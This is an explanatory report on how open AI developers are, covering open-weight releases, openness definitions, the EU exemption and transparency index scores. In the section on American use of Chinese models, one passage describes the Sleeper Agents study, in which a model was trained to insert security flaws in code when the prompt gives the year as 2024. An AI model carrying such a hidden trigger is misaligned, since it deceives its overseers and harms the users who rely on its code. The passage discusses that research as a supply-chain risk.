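Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one and less likely to write answers like the others. If all four are right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Other methods usually need a second large model to estimate how good an answer is, so this method saves a lot of computing. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, the competition on which OpenAI had tested o1, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

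DeepSeek withheld the training problems and the full training code. Within days, Hugging Face started a project called Open R1, which used what DeepSeek had disclosed to reconstruct the missing parts. The version in *Nature* that September added the cost of turning the base model into R1, about $294,000. That figure excludes training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek estimated had cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

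In April 2025 the Chinese internet company Alibaba released its Qwen3 series of models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. When it launched the larger Qwen3-Max that September, it kept the weights private and sold access through its cloud service. Meta did the same a year later, when it released Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder closed.

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, which requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026).

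These companies generally publish the number of weights and training tokens, but not the training text. With those two numbers, the rule of six gives rough estimates of compute, which can be set beside those for two Western models:

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
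| Apertus 70B (Swiss public institutions, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Meta used between 8 and 13 times as much compute as the Chinese companies, largely because theirs are mixture-of-experts models.

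### Non-profits, public institutions and newer companies

The Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus publish the most. Both release their data and code as well as their weights, and neither depends on selling access to its models. The Allen Institute began with money from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and in 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to its work on open models for science. The Swiss team trained Apertus on a public supercomputer.

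Apertus took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, by the estimate above, but it is a weaker model. Its team respected website owners' opt-outs, which limited the data it could use. The two models also differ in design and post-training, so the gap can't be attributed to openness alone.

Some newer American companies have also chosen to be open. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, began by selling Tinker, a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. Customers can download the weights they train. The company has since released its own model, Inkling. Reflection, another American start-up, announced its first model, Beam, in October 2026. Lambert estimated that without Beam and Muse Spark Open, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one.

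### American customers and Washington's response

Some American companies use those Chinese models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of companies using Chinese models. The Record reported in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" that the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

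The security risk of using a Chinese model depends on how a company runs it. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers doesn't have to send customers' data to China, and the developer can't switch the model off. The company may still have trouble telling whether the model contains hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment shows that a developer could do this, but not that any Chinese developer has. The same risk applies to American models, including closed ones, whose weights customers can't inspect.

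American AI companies disagree about how the government should respond to distillation and Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for help in competing against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2026 and that the Trump administration promised to crack down on the practice. Zuckerberg instead defended "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". He also criticised American restrictions for helping foreign laboratories, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

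All three companies would benefit from the policies they favour. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models that others might copy, while Meta was trying to catch up and had open models to promote. Restrictions on distillation would also do little about the weights Chinese developers have already published. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and work well, and the House chairs' proposal for American alternatives addresses that more directly. Meta had released Muse Spark Open five weeks before the chairs' report. According to Kitson, Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States but would welcome Chinese developers using Meta's model.

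### Why some developers stay open

A developer's business model explains these choices better than its size does. Google and Alibaba are both large companies, and each gives away smaller models while selling access to its largest. Anthropic was a small start-up when it decided to keep Claude closed, and DeepSeek was small when it released R1. Meta gave away its best model when it had no API business and stopped as it began to build one. xAI gives away models it has already replaced.

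A commercial lead also seems to make companies less open, though less consistently. A company that is behind can release free weights to win over developers who would otherwise pay a competitor, while a leader has more to lose by doing so. But Google became more secretive just when ChatGPT had put it behind, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed while it was still trying to catch up. Both had decided to compete by selling or running their own products and no longer wanted to share the research behind them.

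Public and charitable funding best explains who publishes training data. A company that publishes its data helps its competitors and gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. A public institution has less to fear from competitors and can treat the data as part of what its funders paid for. Private investors seem willing to fund open weights, judging by Thinking Machines and Reflection, but among the developers compared here, only the Allen Institute and the Swiss institutions routinely publish their full training data.

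A developer's home country also affects its incentives. Many foreign customers hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company's servers, so a Chinese developer can reach them more easily by releasing weights they can run themselves. American companies have less need to reassure customers this way. But Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, which shows that a Chinese company may also prefer to sell its best model, and Meta justified its return to open weights partly by arguing that America should not leave this market to China.

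## What counts as an open AI developer?

Several organisations have published tests of whether an AI model is open. The tests differ mainly on whether the developer must publish the training data and whether the licence may restrict what people do with the model. All of them apply to individual models rather than whole companies, so whether a developer counts as open depends partly on which of its models one looks at.

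### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. Programmers who follow it publish their source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the program. Weights complicate this, because nobody writes them by hand and nobody can read them like code. In October 2024 the organisation released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which sets out what people need in order to modify an AI model. The developer must provide:

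- the weights and any other settings of the trained model
- the complete code for training and running it, including the code that filtered the data
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"

The data information must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list every dataset that others can download or buy, and where to get it. The terms must let people use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose without asking permission, so a licence that banned military use would fail.

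While the Open Source Initiative was drafting its definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. According to the organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, five passed: Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder, Google's T5 and the Allen Institute's OLMo. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required items or had incompatible licences. The organisation stressed that these results were not certifications and that it would not review individual models. No official body rules on whether a new model qualifies, though a developer that misuses the term may be criticised.

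### Classes, levels and scores

Some models that fail the definition are much more open than others, and several tests try to capture the difference. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, divided a release into 17 components, two of them optional, and grouped them into three classes:

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card and data card (a summary of the training data) |
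| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, the test data and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it and checkpoints from during training |

Every component except the training data needs an open licence. The training data may come under any licence or none. If a developer publishes everything but restricts how people may use the weights, the model gets no class. White and colleagues also recommend releasing weights under a licence written for data. Popular licences such as Apache 2.0 are software licences, and no court has settled how well they cover weights, which are lists of numbers.

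*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, focuses more on access than on licences. It describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable and fully open. Developers of downloadable models withhold something, often the training data, while a fully open release includes every component. The staged level is awkward because staged release is a process, so a model can move to another level as planned. GPT-2 started as a staged release and is now downloadable.

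Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) judged models on 14 dimensions in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, including data, weights, code, peer-reviewed papers and licences. A model gets one point for each dimension that is open, half a point if it is partly open and nothing if it is closed. An early OLMo model scored 12.5 out of 14 on their leaderboard, and BloomZ, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, scored 12.

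BLOOM, the base model behind BloomZ, is open by some tests but not others. It counts as fully open on Solaiman's gradient because BigScience developed it in public and released its components. White and colleagues don't consider it open because its licence forbids some harmful uses. The Open Source Initiative thought it would probably pass its test if BigScience changed the licence. The restriction would hardly affect someone studying how language models work, but it might concern a company's lawyers.

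Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted all 14 dimensions equally, so a data sheet describing the training data counts as much as the data itself. They acknowledge that other weights may suit other purposes. They prefer a graded score because a single definition gives corporate lobbyists a single target. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one commenter urged them to add a pass/fail column, arguing that companies had been claiming some "degree of openness" for 26 years because the open-source label is valuable. A clear pass mark is easier to write into a law or a contract, but a researcher learns very little from it about the many models that fail.

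### Must the developer release the training data?

The Open Source AI Definition accepts a detailed description in place of data that a developer can't share. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the definition but called its data-sharing requirements contentious.

The Open Source Initiative's best argument against requiring full data release is that people can often legally train a model on data they may not share. A hospital can't post its patients' scans online, but if it describes them well, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Some laws permit training on a copyrighted work but not republishing it, and communities may want to keep control of Indigenous knowledge. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for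 te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. If open-source AI required full data release, its developers could use only freely shareable data, while closed competitors could also train on data they may not share.

The organisation also argues that training data isn't equivalent to source code. Someone who wants to change a finished model usually fine-tunes the weights and doesn't need the original text.

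Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argued in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that openness lags furthest behind in datasets, and that a definition that is vague about them "risks being toothless". The best argument for releasing the data is that outsiders can find problems the developer missed. Researchers who examined LAION, a public dataset used to train image generators, found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes. A description of the dataset would probably have revealed much less, since it would contain only what the developer noticed and chose to mention.

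A description of the training data may be enough for modifying a model, but auditing it or checking whether test questions inflated its scores requires the data itself. The medical argument is also weaker for general language models, which learn largely from text that was already on the public web. Publishing that text still raises privacy concerns, because a dataset can preserve a page that its author has since deleted. It also raises copyright concerns, because republishing a collection of books carries a legal risk beyond that of training on it. But the Allen Institute and the Swiss team behind Apertus have published their data, so these problems don't always prevent release.

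The Open Source Initiative's answers are closer to its critics' position than the definition is. They include "all legally shareable data" among the things people need to modify a model, but the definition requires only a list of public datasets and where to find them. The organisation acknowledges that such a list becomes less useful as web pages change or disappear.

### The European Union's test

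The EU's AI Act reduces the legal duties of developers that meet its test for openness. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build products on the models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

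The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25. According to *Recital 104*, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse the developer of such a model. The exemption is therefore mainly useful for models some way below the frontier.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licences qualify. A licence fails if it limits people to research or non-commercial use, or requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. A qualifying licence may contain narrow safety restrictions proportionate to the risk, so BLOOM's licence might qualify even though it fails the Open Source Initiative's test. The developer may sell optional support, but charging for commercial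 use disqualifies the model.

Some recent licences are borderline. Muse Spark Open is free only for "many developers", so Meta probably can't use the exemption for it. Kimi K2's licence has an extra condition that applies only to very large products, which counts against it. But the condition only requires those products to display the model's name, and the guidelines allow licences to require attribution.

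A developer can qualify for the exemption without releasing its training code or data. The guidelines justify it by treating published weights, architecture and usage information as a sign of high transparency. That confuses openness with transparency, since a developer can release all three while disclosing almost nothing about how it made the model. Before the law took effect, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that such an exemption would make the open-source label attractive to companies wanting to avoid scrutiny.

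### Six models under five tests

The table below applies the tests to six models. For Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's scoring, it uses the European Open Source AI Index, the successor to their leaderboard. In August 2026, the index listed about 120 models, roughly from most to least open.

| Model | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework | Level on the gradient | Place in the European index | EU exemption |
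|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Fails | No class | API | Not listed | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Fails | No class | Hosted and API | Not listed | No |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Fails | No class | Downloadable, on request | Bottom fifth | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Fails | No class | Downloadable | Middle | Probably |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Fails | No class | Downloadable | Middle | Probably |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Appears to pass | Appears to meet Class I | Fully open | Near the top | Yes |

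GPT-3 and GPT-4 get almost the same marks, although OpenAI disclosed far more about GPT-3. The pass-or-fail tests don't capture this difference because neither model's weights are public. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's dimensions would separate them, since GPT-3 had a peer-reviewed paper that described its architecture and part of its data. GPT-3's API also revealed some information. Solaiman notes that EleutherAI, a research collective, used its own testing software to work out the sizes of the models OpenAI offered through the API.

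Llama 2's licence alone makes it fail three of the tests. Any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. Meta described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss's under Apache 2.0. Both licences are permissive, and both models took less than 10^25 operations to train, so they probably meet the EU's conditions. They might not, because the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, and because DeepSeek first released R1's base model under its own licence.

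Both models fail the Open Source AI Definition because their developers withheld the training code and most information about the data. They also miss the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework because neither has a proper data card. According to the European Open Source AI Index, DeepSeek disclosed little about R1's pretraining data beyond its size (14.8 trillion tokens) and main languages (Chinese and English). Writing a data card takes much less effort than publishing a dataset, so DeepSeek and OpenAI could probably have reached that class easily.

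The index ranks gpt-oss slightly above DeepSeek-R1, but that order may be unreliable. Its entry for gpt-oss lists the same download as both the base model and the final model, although OpenAI never released the base model. In December 2025, its entry for R1 still listed no peer-reviewed paper, three months after *Nature* had published one. Correcting either entry would improve R1's score relative to that of gpt-oss.

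The Open Source Initiative's volunteers tested an earlier OLMo, but the case for calling OLMo 3 open is at least as strong. The European Open Source AI Index lists public data, code, weights and data sheets for OLMo's latest version. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the Allen Institute also released every checkpoint, which Class I requires.

### Open-washing

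Critics call it "open-washing" when a company takes credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need to examine its work. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's main example is Meta, which announced Llama 2 as an "open source large language model", a claim much of the press repeated. They compare open-washing to what happened with fair-trade coffee, which began as a movement to help farmers and became a marketing tool for multinationals as its standards weakened. They also argue that open-washing harms smaller projects that release everything, because these find it harder to attract funding when a large company gets the same credit for releasing less.

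*AI Openness* (2026), a report from the British industry body OpenUK, agrees that Llama 2 was "never open source" but calls its release a critical step towards openness in AI. Both judgements seem fair. Llama 2 was useful to many people who could not have trained their own model, and Meta could have accurately described it as open-weight, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

DeepSeek received similar criticism a few days after R1 came out. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) called its models "at best" open-weight because the company had withheld the data and important parts of the training process.

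White and colleagues attribute some false labels to confusion rather than deceptive marketing, since many developers don't realise that open-source licences suit code better than weights. They cite a finding that about 65% of models on Hugging Face had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do with them.

In August 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen prominent open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Less prominent models may meet the standard. Mozilla's report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its weights, data and training code.

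Releasing weights also doesn't seem to make developers disclose more about their data. *Openness Index V1.0*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2 in the bottom category for disclosing pretraining data, along with the closed models GPT-5 and Grok 4.

### Who gains power from released weights?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that openness by itself changes who controls AI. In a 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they argued that building and selling AI also requires data, labour, software tools, computing power and a way to reach customers, and that a few large companies control most of these. A start-up that fine-tunes a free model often has to rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Large companies can also more easily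 absorb what outsiders build when it is made with popular tools such as PyTorch, which began at Meta.

Some later evidence supports them. In a Mozilla survey, the challenge of using open models that developers named most often was high infrastructure or computing costs (27%). The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. If the developers of these models withhold the code and data, a few teams' decisions about what to filter or reward become the defaults in thousands of products.

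Weights still let people use and study a model independently. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, which they couldn't do with a model that works only through a company's servers. Researchers can also examine a downloaded model's internals and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point out that OpenAI retired its davinci models after many research teams had relied on them, which made much published work hard to reproduce.

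Released weights can also help a smaller company compete. Developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many models. Google's models had received the most requests there for 51 weeks, according to Mozilla, until DeepSeek overtook them in August 2026. However, OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI use, and a gain for DeepSeek does not necessarily benefit the public.

Widder and colleagues are right that outsiders can't use a model's weights to decide what the next model will be like or whether anyone will release it. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, businesses that had built products on Llama could keep their copies but had no say in the decision. They had time to look for an alternative, which customers don't always get when a company retires a model from its API.

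### Three standards for a developer

A developer's models can differ so much in openness that an average would mean little. OpenAI's Whisper ranks in the top fifth of the European index and gpt-oss in the middle, while OpenAI's flagship models don't appear in it. Meta's models range from near the top to near the bottom.

One could call a developer open if it releases the weights of the strongest model it offers, if it publishes enough about its main models for others to replicate them, or if it releases some useful models. The first standard covers only models the developer offers, because outsiders can't know which models it keeps for internal use.

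| Developer | Releases its strongest model | Publishes enough for replication | Releases some useful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes (gpt-oss, Whisper) |
| Anthropic | No | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes (Gemma) |
| Meta | No, since Muse Spark in 2026 | No | Yes (Muse Spark Open) |
| xAI | No | No | Yes (older Grok models) |
| Alibaba | No (Qwen3-Max) | No | Yes (Qwen3) |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No, though it describes its methods | Yes |
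| Moonshot | Yes (Kimi K3) | No | Yes |
| Allen Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swiss team behind Apertus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strongest-model standard tests whether a company will give up its main commercial advantage. It is demanding for Moonshot, because Kimi K3 was close to the frontier. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on a general ability index. But the standard compares a developer's released models only with that developer's own best model. A company with one weak model can pass by releasing it, while OpenAI fails even though gpt-oss may be more useful than that model. Meta used to pass, and it now fails because it built a better model and kept it closed, even though it didn't withdraw any earlier release.

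The replication standard matters most to scientists, and DeepSeek and Moonshot don't meet it. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described the method in enough detail for Hugging Face to start rebuilding the missing parts, but nobody can repeat the training without the unreleased data. A developer can meet the standard even if few people could afford the computing needed to repeat the training.

The chipmaker Nvidia comes close to OLMo's openness with some of its Nemotron models. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave one of them 67 on its openness index, against 89 for OLMo, partly because Nvidia had published training datasets and detailed reports. Nvidia sells the chips that other developers would use to train their own models, so it has more to gain from replication than a company that sells access to a model.

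If releasing some useful models is enough to count as open, nearly every large developer qualifies. That standard makes sense for a business that only wants a free model to run, but it reveals little about a developer's openness policy, because a developer can meet it by releasing models it no longer needs. It also overlooks other contributions, so Anthropic fails it despite having released a dataset and research software.

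OpenAI is therefore an open developer only by the easiest of these standards, which Google, Meta and xAI also meet. People who worry about a few companies controlling the most capable AI have good reason to prefer the strongest-model standard, because it applies to the models that give those companies their power. OpenAI has not met that standard with a language model since it finished releasing GPT-2 in 2019.

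## How has the change in openness been measured?

The European Open Source AI Index and similar tests grade individual models. Measuring whether companies have changed requires asking them the same questions every year. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton has published three times since October 2023, comes closest to doing this. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The index measures what companies disclose about these models more than what they release, so only one of its 100 questions is about whether the weights are public.

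### How a company gets its score

In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues used 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. Thirty-four cover what went into a model, such as data, human labour, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its design, abilities and risks. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company earns one point for each disclosure that meets the standard.

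One indicator, for example, gives companies a point for disclosing which abilities they deliberately tried to improve in post-training. Seven of the 13 companies earned it. In the first two editions, a company could earn a similar point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues tightened the requirement because readers learned nothing useful from phrases as broad as "text generation".

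Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could contest them or disclose more information. Scores then rose by nearly ten points on average, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into responding.

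| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

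The averages for 2023 and 2024 include some companies that the team didn't score in 2025. The 2025 average is 40.69, which appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and as 41 on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One passage in the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but these must be errors, because the 13 scores average 40.69 only if Anthropic has 46 and Meta 31. Stanford's similarly named AI Index is a different, annual publication that quotes these averages without adding separate evidence for them.

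All indicators count equally, so publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies do, earns as many points as disclosing the compute for the final training run, which only IBM and Writer do. OpenAI's 35 points for its reasoning model o3 are very unevenly spread. It got nothing for the properties of its training data, its compute or basic information about the model, but 80% for the safeguards built into the model and full marks for those it offers to people who build on it. OpenAI's system cards have the same imbalance.

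The average also counts every company equally, however powerful its models are. IBM's 95 was for Granite 3.3, a family of small models, so it raises the average without reflecting any more openness about frontier models. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models, with 8 billion parameters, cost about $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

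### How much of the fall is real?

The average score rose by 21 points in 2024 and fell by 17 in 2025. Neither number measures only how companies changed, because the team also changed its methods.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but collected the information differently. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to submit reports. Information that companies disclosed for the first time in this process added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise. The gain was real because the researchers published the reports, but much of it came from companies answering a questionnaire rather than from better documents about their models. OpenAI gained only one point, and its single new disclosure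 was that it had withdrawn a detector for machine-written text because it wasn't accurate enough.

The 2023 scores were probably a little too low. In 2025, Wan and colleagues used an AI agent alongside their own search for information about the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators. Not all of it would have earned a point, but the researchers who searched without an agent in 2023 must have missed some public information.

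The 2024 average was probably too high for the industry as a whole, because the team scored only the 14 companies, out of 19 it approached, that agreed to submit reports, and companies that won't submit one are likely to be secretive. xAI was one of the five that didn't take part. In 2025 only seven of 23 companies agreed, and the team wrote reports for six others, including xAI, which tied for last place. The seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. Some of that gap must come from companies knowing things about their models that outsiders can't find, and some from the more secretive companies refusing to take part.

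The published scores contain enough information to separate the companies that joined or left from those that changed:

| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine that the team also scored in 2025, with their 2024 scores | 55.3 |
| The same nine, with their 2025 scores | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 |

Only about six points of the 17-point drop come from companies with comparable scores in both years. The departure of five companies, which had averaged about 63, lowered the average by 2.6 points. Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5, lowered it by another 8.5. Those four companies may have been just as secretive a year earlier.

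The six-point fall is also hard to interpret because the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same in 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder. For instance, a company now had to publish its code and prompts to get credit for an evaluation that outsiders could repeat. Some became easier, such as those that ask only for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. To tell how much of the fall came from harder indicators and how much from worse disclosure, someone would have to score the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

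### The six companies in every edition

AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the only companies in all three editions. Their average disclosure score rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025.

However, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started from very low scores, account for all of the improvement since 2023. The other four companies averaged 44.5 in 2023, 51.8 in 2024 and 38.3 in 2025. Of those four, Anthropic gained ten points and Google one between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Meta and OpenAI went from being the two most transparent of the six companies to the two least transparent.

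Comparing the same companies removes the effect of companies joining or leaving, but not the effects of new questions, new models or a new way of collecting information. The collection method matters most for Anthropic, which submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, though its staff did comment on the team's draft. It can't explain the declines at OpenAI and Meta, which wrote their own reports in both years. Harder questions can't easily explain those declines either, because Google and Amazon faced the same questions and lost only six and two points. OpenAI and Meta probably did become less open, but their drops of 14 and 29 points don't reliably measure by how much.

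The index also started too late to capture OpenAI's largest change. Its first edition came out seven months after the GPT-4 report, and it scored OpenAI on GPT-4 in both 2023 and 2024. If it had begun in 2020 with GPT-3, it would presumably have recorded a steep fall in what OpenAI disclosed about training, perhaps partly offset by new disclosures about risks. The 2025 scores cover models that companies chose as their flagships in May of that year, so they leave out gpt-oss, the GPT-6 system cards and Meta's Muse models.

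### Disclosures that companies stopped making

Some of the index's best evidence of decline comes from individual companies' disclosures rather than the averages. Wan and colleagues looked for cases where a company had stopped disclosing a particular fact.

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and its training compute in 2024, but neither in 2025.
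- Meta described the kinds of harmful behaviour it had considered for Llama 2 in a technical report. It published no technical report for Llama 4.
- OpenAI's GPT-4 system card explained how it combined human reviewers with automated checks, and when it warned, suspended or banned users. The o3 card had much less on enforcement.

These comparisons are convincing because the company and the question stay the same in each one, but they vary in importance. Microsoft's role at OpenAI was well known, so outsiders lost little when OpenAI stopped confirming it. In another listed case, Meta first disclosed that it used 16,000 chips, and later disclosed only the chip type and total chip-hours. Outsiders can estimate compute from chip-hours, so they lost less than the missing chip count might suggest. Missing technical reports matter far more because each one would have covered dozens of questions.

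Mistral, a French developer, had the largest fall, from 55 to 18. The 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and the 2025 score was for Medium 3, a closed one. Closing the weights could directly lower the score by only one point. Mistral also lost all 15 points it had earned for explaining what went into its model, and it didn't submit a report in 2025.

Companies have also become more explicit about refusing to disclose information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect its competitive position. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. An explicit refusal is more informative than silence, which could also mean that nobody at the company had thought about the question.

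A point shows that a company disclosed information, but not that the information was accurate. In the 2024 edition, Writer reported training on 1,024 chips for 74 days, which comes to about 1.8 million chip-hours if all the chips ran the whole time. But it gave the total as 910,000. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as chips sitting idle half the time, but Bommasani and colleagues repeated both figures without explaining it.

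### How little AI start-ups publish in journals and preprints

Openness can also be measured by counting scientific papers. In 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, drew attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research behind Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose claims turned out to be fraudulent. In a preprint posted in July 2026, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, Ioannidis and colleagues examined whether AI companies also lacked peer-reviewed research. A unicorn is a private company worth more than $1 billion.

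*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published research papers"), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily by 许 (2026), describes a study of all 317 AI unicorns that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. The researchers counted papers in which someone from the company had a leading author role, and found 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, or 2,077 in total. More than half of the companies had none. In 2025, unicorns produced about one in every thousand AI papers.

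The papers that did exist came from very few companies. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. But only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. Many of those employees don't do research, so it would be more informative to compare the eight with the number of researchers, which the source doesn't give.

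Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told the newspaper that start-ups move faster than peer review, which can take months or years. Many therefore announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or data, and the preprint didn't track these. Ghosh thought where a company publishes mattered less than whether it releases enough for others to check and build on the work.

This objection is strong where a company releases something people can test. OpenAI's gpt-oss weights are more useful to most researchers than another conference paper would be, but a count of papers leaves them out. The objection is weaker for a blog post that reports a score without the method, because such a post doesn't help anyone tell whether the company's claims are true and repeatable, which was Ioannidis's main concern.

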